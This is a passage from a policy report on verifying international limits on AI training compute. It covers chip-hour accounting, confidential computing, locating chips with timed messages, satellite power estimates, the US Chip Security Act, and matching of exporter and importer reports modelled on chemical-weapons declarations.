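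### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method for data centres that a state has declared. It resembles the plutonium balance. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check that the entries are true. The operator then shows that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden run. The natural unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour.

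A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a training run gets 40 per cent of the chips' 8-bit peak, 10^25 operations take

10^25 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours.

Suppose inspectors have confirmed jobs that used 4 million chip-hours. That leaves 3.2 million unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden run. But if the operator's engineers can get 50 per cent of the chips' peak performance, the run takes only 2.8 million chip-hours and would fit. Even without that efficiency, it would fit if they spread it over two such months or sites. To rule out a single run of 2.8 million chip-hours over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for about 97 per cent of the site's capacity.

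The result therefore depends heavily on how efficiently the operator could have used its chips, and an operator planning to cheat would want inspectors to underestimate that efficiency. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency among their open research problems. An operator could also claim that a real job took twice as long as it did, then use the spare hours for something else.

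To check that a declared job is genuine, a verifier has to repeat part of it. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. A verifier could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the verifier chooses the stretch at random, the operator can't prepare a few honest stretches for inspection and falsify the rest. Small numerical differences between runs can complicate the comparison. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial repeat.

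Baker and colleagues would not rely on repeated runs alone. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself:

- security features in the chips, which could log traces of their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities, to check whether the declared jobs explain the site's total activity
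- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A cheating state would have to get past every layer. But the network devices and the sensors would probably both need small, physically secured computing clusters for analysis, so a weakness in those clusters could affect both layers. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, and IAEA inspectors can already interview operators during some visits. It is unclear how much these layers would reveal, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They based their analysis on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and RAND circulated it as a working paper before formal peer review.

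Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder check that needs no access to code. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while running a finished model (inference) requires much less. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict its connection to everything else. The operator could still serve customers but could not efficiently join the groups for a large training run. A single group of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 operations at half its peak speed. This check seems the most practical of the technical ideas because it needs only small changes to existing technology, but it suits only sites that run finished models. A site that trained permitted models on thousands of chips would still need some form of accounting.

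All of these checks require inspectors to know the site exists. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They concede that requiring states to gather their chips in declared facilities may not be enough if a government undermines its own search. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than look for hidden buildings. That would also require transfer records, so domestic monitoring would supplement transfer reporting.

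### Keeping models and data secret

The obvious objection to monitoring inside countries is that a rival could use inspections to steal companies' most valuable models or secret military data, because inspectors would need access to the places where these are kept.

The draft treaty offers limited protection against this. Officials could examine training code and data only under supervision, the site would log their access, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But the technical body could ask for copies of a monitored model at any stage, including the finished model, and a state would have to trust the body to keep them secure. The treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites. Its authors admit that this unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if states think it unfair.

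Harack and colleagues try to avoid showing the secrets to anyone. While a job runs, hardware at the site produces a "cryptographic commitment" (the digital fingerprint mentioned in the table), a short string calculated from the code, data and model. Any change to these files would change the string, but nobody can use it to reconstruct them. The verifying state keeps the string. Later the operator, who has kept the files, sends them in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure. Computers there confirm that the files match the string and test whether the job obeyed the rules, for example by checking its size. The states see only the result, and the verifying state can keep its own tests secret too.

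A matching string proves only that the operator submitted the files it used for the declared job. The operator could have run another job and produced no string for it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that both sides inspect the hardware in all relevant data centres and then monitor it continuously. Their design can keep the contents of a computation secret, but other states would still learn a good deal about the machines and the buildings.

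Some parts of this design, such as cryptographic commitments, are well tested. One way to produce these commitments is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware and is already available on some leading AI chips. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and Harack and colleagues themselves want more research on how well confidential computing would resist extremely sophisticated attacks. Their alternative, putting verification hardware into the network, avoids relying on the AI chips, but they say its difficulty and cost are still unknown.

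The neutral data centre was also only a plan in 2025, and Harack and colleagues were asking for research on how to build one. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". States would also have to trust the monitoring devices, since a device that can read network traffic could pass it on to a foreign intelligence service. Nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Harack and colleagues prefer simpler devices that rival states could make together in older factories. They think states might be able to design, build and install these devices in as little as several months.

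Other estimates are longer. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one type of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. Scher and colleagues expect that built-in mechanisms strong enough to let inspectors monitor chips remotely would take two to five years to develop. They took that range from a 2024 study, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since.

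The confidentiality measures are therefore plausible but unproven as a system. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies in their scheme had yet to be built or stress-tested. Before letting a rival's equipment into its most sensitive data centres, a government would want to see skilled attackers try to steal secrets through it in trials. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and tests of this kind.

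Scher and Thiergart are right that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. But more access usually exposes more of the secrets the technology was meant to protect. States that wanted to begin monitoring within a year would probably have to let inspectors see more than the Oxford design allows, or settle for simpler measures such as counting chips and limiting the connections between them.

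## The case for checking chips and sites from a distance

A government that refuses foreign inspectors may still let its AI chips respond to messages from a server abroad, and it can't prevent foreign satellites from photographing its data centres. Some researchers hope to use these responses and images to learn where chips are and how large a site is, without reading the operator's records or entering the building.

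Much of the work on locating chips comes from people who want to enforce US export controls. They need to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in China, a much narrower problem than finding out what the chip is computing. Avellar would use timed messages to check a chip's location, and would separately have exporters check its user and purpose against company filings and other public records.

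### How a timed message locates a chip

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several ways of finding a chip. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but its signals often can't reach equipment inside a data centre, and people can fake them cheaply. Methods that rely on mobile masts or wifi networks are also easy to fool. IAPS prefers to time messages between the chip and a server in a known place:

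1. The server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. If it is valid, the reply came from that particular chip, which could not have prepared it in advance because nobody could predict the number.
4. The server halves the delay and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be further away than the result.

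Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, so the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The greatest possible distance is therefore

5 × 300 = 1,500 km at the speed of light, or

5 × 200 = 1,000 km through fibre.

The time the chip spends signing counts as travel time. One extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit, which makes the result less precise but not wrong.

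If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and the mainland is further. But the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia, southern Vietnam or much of Indonesia.

Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. In that time, a signal could travel through fibre to a point 35,600 km away and back, and no two places on Earth are that far apart. The average between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart as Seoul and Shanghai, was slightly shorter. IAPS therefore suggests a strict time limit. If a chip misses it, the test hasn't ruled out that the chip is in the forbidden country. For a server in Singapore and a chip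 that might be in Hainan, the limit would be about 13 milliseconds, based on the speed of light.

Nobody can beat the speed of light, but when IAPS applied that limit to real network delays, it found that honest owners might fail to prove their chips' location more than half the time. Using the slower speed of signals in fibre as the limit lets more of them pass, but it assumes that nobody has a faster connection.

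Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. IAPS cites recent methods with a median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either accuracy would distinguish Malaysia from China, but close neighbours are harder to tell apart. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a server in Gdansk would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, even using the fibre limit on signal speed.

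The system would be cheap by the standards of arms control. IAPS estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and that it probably wouldn't need new hardware in the chips. Regions far from restricted countries, such as South America and Africa, would need only a few servers each. East Asia and Eastern Europe would need many more, roughly one for each major city or small region.

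### What a valid reply leaves unknown

A valid reply shows that a chip with a particular key was not in a distant country at that moment. It does not show who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is computing. A chip near Singapore would send the same reply whether its user was nearby or in Beijing.

Other governments would also have to work out why a chip hadn't replied. It could be in a warehouse, on a scrap heap or in a secret data centre with no outside connection. Avellar points out that timed messages reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage. In the earlier example, country A declared 10,000 chips from country B but had received another 4,000 through country C. If those 4,000 chips replied from A's territory, their replies would expose the omission. If they never replied and somebody had kept a register of serial numbers, other governments would know that 4,000 chips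 were missing but not which country to accuse.

Chips without the feature don't reply, so adding it to American chips would not help locate the chips China makes for itself unless China agreed to add it too. Like transfer reporting, the checks therefore reveal most about countries that buy their chips abroad.

The scheme depends on the secrecy of the chip's key, the security of the servers and the assumed speed of the network, and a capable opponent might cheat by attacking any of them. IAPS concludes that even the best versions would not reliably locate chips held by a determined opponent, but it expects them to deter most companies, which have a lot to lose if caught. Treaty verification is harder because a state has far more resources, including intelligence agencies, and may not care about being caught. A state that has just signed an agreement probably would care, at least until it decided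 to leave.

### How close the technology is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or restricting their use. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" that engineers need no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These ratings matter most here:

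| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Timed messages, in software | Near-term | A chip's approximate location |
| Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D | The same, against a more capable opponent |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | That a site uses a lot of electricity |
| Power monitoring combined with other signals | Near-term | That the electricity is probably going to AI |
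| Meters built into chips | Requires R&D | How many operations each chip has performed |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | What is in the building during the visit |

The rating for timed messages relies largely on the IAPS study, so it isn't an independent assessment, and neither work reports a trial against people trying to cheat. Ansari points out that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof chips if tampering leaves traces that a verifier can detect. The IAEA works on a similar principle.

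A meter built into the chip would come closest to checking a declaration of use from a distance. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

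Even a perfect meter of a site's total operations couldn't show on its own that anyone had broken the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak performs 10^25 operations about every 29 days, whatever it is doing, so its total could pass the limit without any single training run doing so. The verifier would also have to know which operations belonged to the same run, which would require the job registers and repeated samples that inspectors would use on site.

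### The Chip Security Act

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks to make sure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, presented the bill as consistent with the plan.

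The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The vote came soon after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

The committee's text is milder than the term "chip tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, under which the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The requirement would apply to covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism should show "to the maximum extent practicable" whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Timed messages and periodic audits at the buyer's premises would both qualify. ZDNet Korea adds that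 the bill would not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that the secretary could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The objection seems fair, although the Commerce Department could require unannounced visits when it writes the rules.

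By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved this, according to anonymous sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

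If the bill becomes law, it will help the United States police its own exports. It would not create an exchange of information between states, and the text that Rehman quotes covers chips abroad but not those that American companies install at home. China, for example, would be unlikely to accept such a one-sided arrangement as verification. The law also might not lead to any checks from a distance, because the Commerce Department could decide that audits were enough.

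### Objections from industry and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have been less worried. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm his account, so the claim rests on the word of Foster, who is promoting the bill.

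Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software to help data-centre operators keep track of their GPUs. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the company said customers could choose whether to use it to verify location and that it was not a "kill switch". On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

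Nvidia can't easily call location checks infeasible while requiring them of its customers. But it gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News, and it is unclear how well the checks would work against an owner who wanted to defeat them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses message delays together with data from the servers. Nvidia's technical introduction does not explain how the software determines location, but it does explain that chips can sign evidence of their identity and condition if they belong to the Blackwell or Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 but can't obtain signed evidence from it.

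Sellers also worry about the burden on honest buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said the new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He objected mainly to the extra compliance work for customers who had already passed background checks. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval, so location checks might ease trade if governments accepted them in place of slower procedures.

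The Chinese government's objection is about control over the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no hidden access or remote off switch, and argued that adding them would make the chips easier to hack.

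A timed message can't switch off a chip. But IAPS suggests that chips could disable themselves or lose performance if nobody could verify their location, so Chinese officials have some reason to see tracking as a step towards remote control. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shut-off because of the power it would give to whoever controlled it. An agreement could reduce this problem by banning shut-off and letting both sides run servers and examine the software. China would still have to agree to keep software from a foreign supplier connected to a foreign server, in the data centres it most wants to protect.

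### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Satellites can observe a data centre without its owner's cooperation or any monitoring function in the chips. A large data centre has a recognisable building, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, often on the roof. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. An analyst who can count the cooling units and identify their type can therefore estimate how much power the site could use. But builders usually install spare units and may finish the cooling long before the chips arrive.

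Infrared images show heat, which gives some idea of whether the site is running. Ansari notes that they can also help find undeclared data centres. An electricity meter would be far more accurate than either kind of image, but the operator or the utility holds its readings, and a state that withholds its deployment records would probably withhold those too.

According to Ansari, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial calculation, and no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. That is a serious gap if one government wants to use such evidence to accuse another.

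Smaller training runs may not stand out. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model that an international research project trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, less than a thousandth of what the largest AI data centres use. A run of 10^25 operations would need far more energy than BLOOM, but it could take place inside a site that already uses hundreds of megawatts for other work.

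### From megawatts to a number of chips

Suppose analysts establish that a data centre uses 100 megawatts on average, and that it contains only AI chips and the equipment that serves them. They can estimate the number of chips from three further figures:

chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead × average load)

Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server. It is about 1.3 kW for an H100 at full load and around 2 kW for some newer chips. Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so a figure of 1.25 means that cooling and other losses add a quarter. Average load is the share of their full power that the machines actually draw. Middle values of 1.6 kW, 1.25 and 75 per cent give

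100,000 kW ÷ (1.6 × 1.25 × 0.75) ≈ 67,000 chips.

The ranges in this table are illustrative assumptions. The first three rows change one figure and keep the middle values for the others.

| What varies | Assumed range | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 2 kW to 1.3 kW | 53,000 to 82,000 |
| Overhead | 1.5 to 1.1 | 56,000 to 76,000 |
| Average load | 90% to 60% | 56,000 to 83,000 |
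| All three | As above | 37,000 to 117,000 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, even though the analysts knew the site's power exactly. If they had estimated the power from satellite images, with an error of up to 20 per cent either way, the range would have widened to between 30,000 and 140,000 chips.

Such an estimate is a weak check on a declared stock. If the operator declared 60,000 chips and had 100,000, the figures would not contradict the declaration. The 4,000 undeclared chips in the example of country A would add only about 6 megawatts, which nobody could detect from outside a 100-megawatt site. In a separate building, they would use about as much power as a medium-sized factory, and finding them would depend on where analysts thought to look.

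Outside observation is better at detecting large differences. If a state declared 5,000 chips at the site, even the lowest estimate would show that something was wrong, unless the state could name another use for the electricity. Satellites could also help check whether the declaration is complete by revealing new data centres missing from the declared list.

The width of the range hardly matters for checking the declaration that nobody trained a model above 10^25 operations. Such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, or half that if the developers use 8-bit numbers. Even at the slower 16-bit rate, the site could finish it in about eight days with 37,000 H100s, or two and a half days with 117,000. The site had ample capacity for a forbidden run in either case, so a more accurate count would not reveal whether one took place.

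### Whether this avoids domestic monitoring

Supporters argue, with good reason, that checks from a distance avoid the main difficulties of domestic monitoring. No foreigner enters the building, and a timed message doesn't touch the code, data or model on the chip. The method lets owners support their own claims about where their chips are, and they can decline to answer. IAPS stresses that it therefore doesn't allow one-sided surveillance. Satellites are even less intrusive, since states have long tolerated them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to verify their arms treaties, well before the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile plants.

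Critics can answer that a chip in a Shanghai data centre is inside China, so checking that it is there means checking what China holds. The option to decline may also mean little if a regulator treats silence as a sign of smuggling and stops further sales.

Software that checks where chips are can easily expand to collect much more, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows. It runs on the customer's servers and sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, including an inventory of the chips, their power use and how busy they are. Customers can inspect the code, and Nvidia says it collects only data about the machines. But such data can reveal something about the work the chips are doing. In tests that Ansari cites, programs using power, network and chip-activity data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. These tests assumed cooperative cloud providers, and nobody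 had systematically tried to fool the programs. Still, a foreign company that receives this data every day knows more about a data centre than an inspector who counts the racks twice a year.

Whether remote checks count as domestic monitoring depends on what information leaves the site. Satellite images don't require the observed state to accept any monitoring. A signed, timestamped reply is domestic monitoring, strictly speaking, but it reveals so little that a government might reasonably treat it as an extension of transfer reporting. Continuous data on power and activity is fully domestic monitoring, even though nobody crosses the border to collect it.

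Checks from a distance can also lead to a site visit. Avellar would use timed messages as a first alarm and follow up suspicious results with a video tour or a visit. Video is cheaper, but the operator can stage it or fabricate it with AI, so more serious suspicions would need a visit. If a state accepts the messages but refuses every visit, other governments can't investigate the alarms.

The messages would be most useful for following chips after a reported transfer, for example to catch an unreported re-export from Malaysia. A reply from a server room near Kuala Lumpur would support the original exporter's records, while a reply that could only have come from another continent would contradict them. Nobody would need to ask the Malaysian operator what the chips were for.

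## Can exporters' and importers' reports be checked against each other?

A reply from a chip near Kuala Lumpur can support an export record only if somebody recorded that chip correctly. Transfer reports can be checked for such errors because the exporting and importing governments both describe the same shipment. In report matching, either government, or a secretariat that works for both, compares the two entries and asks about any difference. Officials have tried this for decades with traded chemicals, but most of the larger entries do not match.

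### From two reports to one record

For AI chips, the procedure could work like this:

1. The governments agree on item codes and a unit. The obvious unit is the chip, so a server with eight chips counts as eight.
2. The exporter gives the shipment a unique number and lists the chips' serial numbers. The importer takes the shipment number from the documents but reads the serial numbers off the hardware.
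3. The governments set a time window. For example, an import entry has to appear within 60 days of dispatch.
4. A computer pairs the entries and lists those that differ or have no partner.
5. The secretariat sends the same query to both governments.
6. Officials compare invoices, airline waybills and customs entries. If these don't settle the matter, somebody counts the chips.

Ordinary customs codes are too broad for the first step. Most countries share the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System, but code 8473.30 covers parts for every kind of computer, so an AI accelerator board can have the same code as a part for an office PC. The American codes 3A090 and 4A090 are much narrower, and a chip agreement would need both the exporting and importing countries to use something like them.

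### A shipment that arrives 800 chips short

Suppose country A reports that it sent 10,000 chips to country B. B reports that it received 9,200 and re-exported 3,000 of them to country C, which reports receiving 2,500. A's and B's figures differ by 800, and B's and C's by 500.

These gaps make it hard to say how many of the chips are still in B. B's own figures imply 6,200 (9,200 − 3,000), but A's and C's imply 7,500 (10,000 − 2,500). The difference matters because 1,300 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak could perform 10^25 operations in less than four months.

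Yet every chip could be where it should be. Perhaps 800 of them travelled in 100 servers and B's customs counted each server as one item, which would leave 700 chips out of its total. Another 100 left A on 29 December and reached B in January, so they will appear in B's next report. Officials in C recorded 500 chips as imports from Taiwan, where TSMC made them, instead of from B, which sent them. That mistake would also create a mismatch between C and Taiwan.

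Nobody could work this out from the size of the gaps, but a few extra fields in the reports would settle it:

| Innocent cause | Field that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next | Dates of dispatch and arrival |
| One side counts servers and the other counts chips | Number of chips in each item |
| One side records where the chips were made, the other where they came from | Separate fields for country of origin and country of dispatch |
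| The exporter names a country that the chips only passed through | Country of final destination |
| A buyer returns faulty chips and receives replacements | Serial numbers |

Totals can also match when they shouldn't. If smugglers took 800 chips on the way to B, and B's customs counted another 800 twice, once as components and once inside servers, both governments would report 10,000. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the duplicates and the missing chips.

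### Most chemical declarations fail to match

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little peaceful use, while industry makes and trades many of the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. Every year, states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they imported from and exported to each other country. The secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporters' figures with the importers'.

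According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy occurs when one state declares an amount above a set threshold and its partner declares nothing, or when both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne or less for Schedule 2 chemicals. The 2019 figures below come from the Stimson Center, the 2021 figures from a draft OPCW annual report (2023), and the 2023 figures from a later OPCW annual report (2025).

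| Year of trade | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The discrepancies for 2023 involved 89 states, so carelessness by a few governments can't explain them. One innocent difference can produce several discrepancies, so they don't mean that 70 per cent of the trade is suspicious. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives the example of a state that declares an export of 58 tonnes of a mixture, while its partner declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but the secretariat records three discrepancies. A shipment at the end of December can also cause a discrepancy in each of two years.

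The OPCW says drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of mismatches. Officials type the wrong number, enter litres instead of kilograms, or confuse kilograms with tonnes. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" there means one and a half tonnes. Officials also mistake one chemical for another, give the weight of a whole mixture instead of the listed chemical in it, or name a country that the goods only passed through. A government may also not know about chemicals that arrive at its free port.

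Chips would avoid some of these problems because they are counted in whole numbers and have no concentration to measure. Other problems have close equivalents. For example, an official can count a server as one item or count the listed items inside it, much as with a chemical mixture. Free ports would cause the same trouble for chips as for chemicals, and probably more, since a few thousand chips take up much less room than 30 tonnes of chemicals.

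National thresholds would need particular care, because the Convention applies its thresholds to a country's annual total, but some governments apply them to each company and so leave out small traders. In one of the OPCW's examples, one state therefore declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while its partner declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. Britain, by contrast, has no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). If country A excused companies from reporting sales of fewer than 100 chips and country B recorded every import, a dealer's sales of 60 chips at a time would appear only in B's figures.

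### Attempts to reduce the discrepancies

The secretariat writes to the states concerned, and each gives the cause of the discrepancy on a form. If a state finds a mistake in its own figures, the secretariat treats the reply as a correction. If the cause is an end-of-year shipment, the secretariat leaves the declarations unchanged and deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years. States refer to each case by a code so that an ordinary email does not reveal the trading partner.

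A state can choose "not identified" on the form if it has checked its data and found nothing wrong. If the exporter and the importer both choose it, each has confirmed its own figure, even though the two figures can't both be right. The OPCW's report for 2024 doesn't say how many such cases there were. It says only that the secretariat kept following up and working with states to reduce discrepancies.

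States have also tried to prevent discrepancies. In 2008 they agreed on what "import" and "export" mean in these declarations, partly to reduce mismatches, as a WTO guide explains. Five years later a review conference noted that discrepancies continued, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added guidance on resolving them, and in November 2024 officials from 128 states discussed best practices and the role of customs at a meeting described by the OPCW (2025). The share with discrepancies was still at least 70 per cent in each of the three years in the table.

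In 2022 states also discussed a prototype based on a distributed ledger, a shared database that each participant keeps a copy of. The exporter and importer of a chip shipment could both sign a single entry in such a ledger instead of writing two separate ones. This would prevent many mismatches, but the signatures would show only that the parties agreed on the entry.

### Schedule 1 chemicals match much better

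Seventeen states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. In 28 cases, both the sender and the receiver notified the OPCW beforehand and declared the transfer afterwards. The share was lower for 2021, at 19 of 23, but still far higher than for the other schedules.

The rules for Schedule 1 are stricter. Both governments normally have to notify the secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer, and the receiver may not pass the chemical on to a third country. Officials therefore deal with individual shipments they already know about, whereas for Schedules 2 and 3 they add up a year's trade from company reports. The small number of transfers must also help.

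Prior notice from both sides looks feasible for AI chips. A country that imported 300,000 chips a year in shipments of ten eight-chip servers would have to give notice of 3,750 shipments a year, or about ten a day. That is far more than 29 a year, but customs agencies process much larger numbers of electronic entries. Small resellers would add to the work.

The same report includes another case, in which two governments counted the same objects and agreed closely. China and Japan each declare the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. At the end of 2024 China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665, a difference of 12. The two countries cooperate on destroying these weapons, at sites open to international inspectors, so their counts are much easier to reconcile than trade statistics.

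A lower rate of innocent mismatches would make real diversions easier to find. Suppose a register compares 800 entries a year and five of them differ because somebody diverted the goods. If 70 per cent of the other 795 also fail to match, investigators have about 560 mismatches to look into, and fewer than one in a hundred is a diversion. If only 3 per cent of the 795 failed to match, which is close to the Schedule 1 figure for 2023, they would have about 29 mismatches, and roughly one in six would be a diversion. A government that received 560 queries would be tempted to send routine answers, but it could realistically look for the goods if it received only 29.

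### Nuclear exports and conventional arms

The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires less of importers. Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and material, such as reactor vessels and centrifuge parts, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. For each export, the report includes the identity and quantity of the goods, the date, and the place where the buyer intends to use them. The importing state reports only if the agency asks it to confirm an export, and it then has 60 days to answer.

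A shipment on 2 January 2027 would appear in a report by 30 May. If the agency asked the importer about it that day, the answer would be due by 29 July. This is slow for AI chips, but it is ten months before the first report would be due under the Arms Trade Treaty's timetable.

Confirmation on request would suit a chip agreement with a few large exporters and many importers with small customs services. A secretariat could ask importers to confirm every large shipment and a random sample of the rest. But if an exporter left out a shipment, the secretariat would have no entry to ask about and no import report in which to find the omission. The IAEA keeps safeguards information confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a mismatch rate like the OPCW's.

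The IAEA receives reports of both exports and imports of nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists a 1974 circular on these notifications. Uranium and plutonium evidently seemed important enough to justify the extra reporting, and a state worried about AI could make the same argument for chips.

Reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms are harder to match because each state decides when a transfer has taken place. An exporter may report tanks when the buyer becomes their owner, while the importer reports them when they arrive, which might not be until the following year. Many states don't report at all, and the Arms Trade Treaty lets exporters report the exports they licensed instead of those they delivered. A chip agreement could avoid these problems by counting only physical deliveries and requiring every importer to report, even for periods when it imported nothing.

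### Two reports that agree and are both wrong

Matching can't detect a transfer that neither side reports. In the earlier example, 4,000 chips reached country A through country C. If neither country reported them, there would be no reports to compare. This could happen if the two governments were allies who wanted to hide a military project, or if a smuggler had deceived both.

Evidence of a transfer that neither country reported has to come from other sources, such as the manufacturer's records. If TSMC made the chips and a packager listed their serial numbers, investigators could notice that 4,000 of them had left the factory and never appeared in any country's reports. They would then know where the chips were last recorded, but not where they went.

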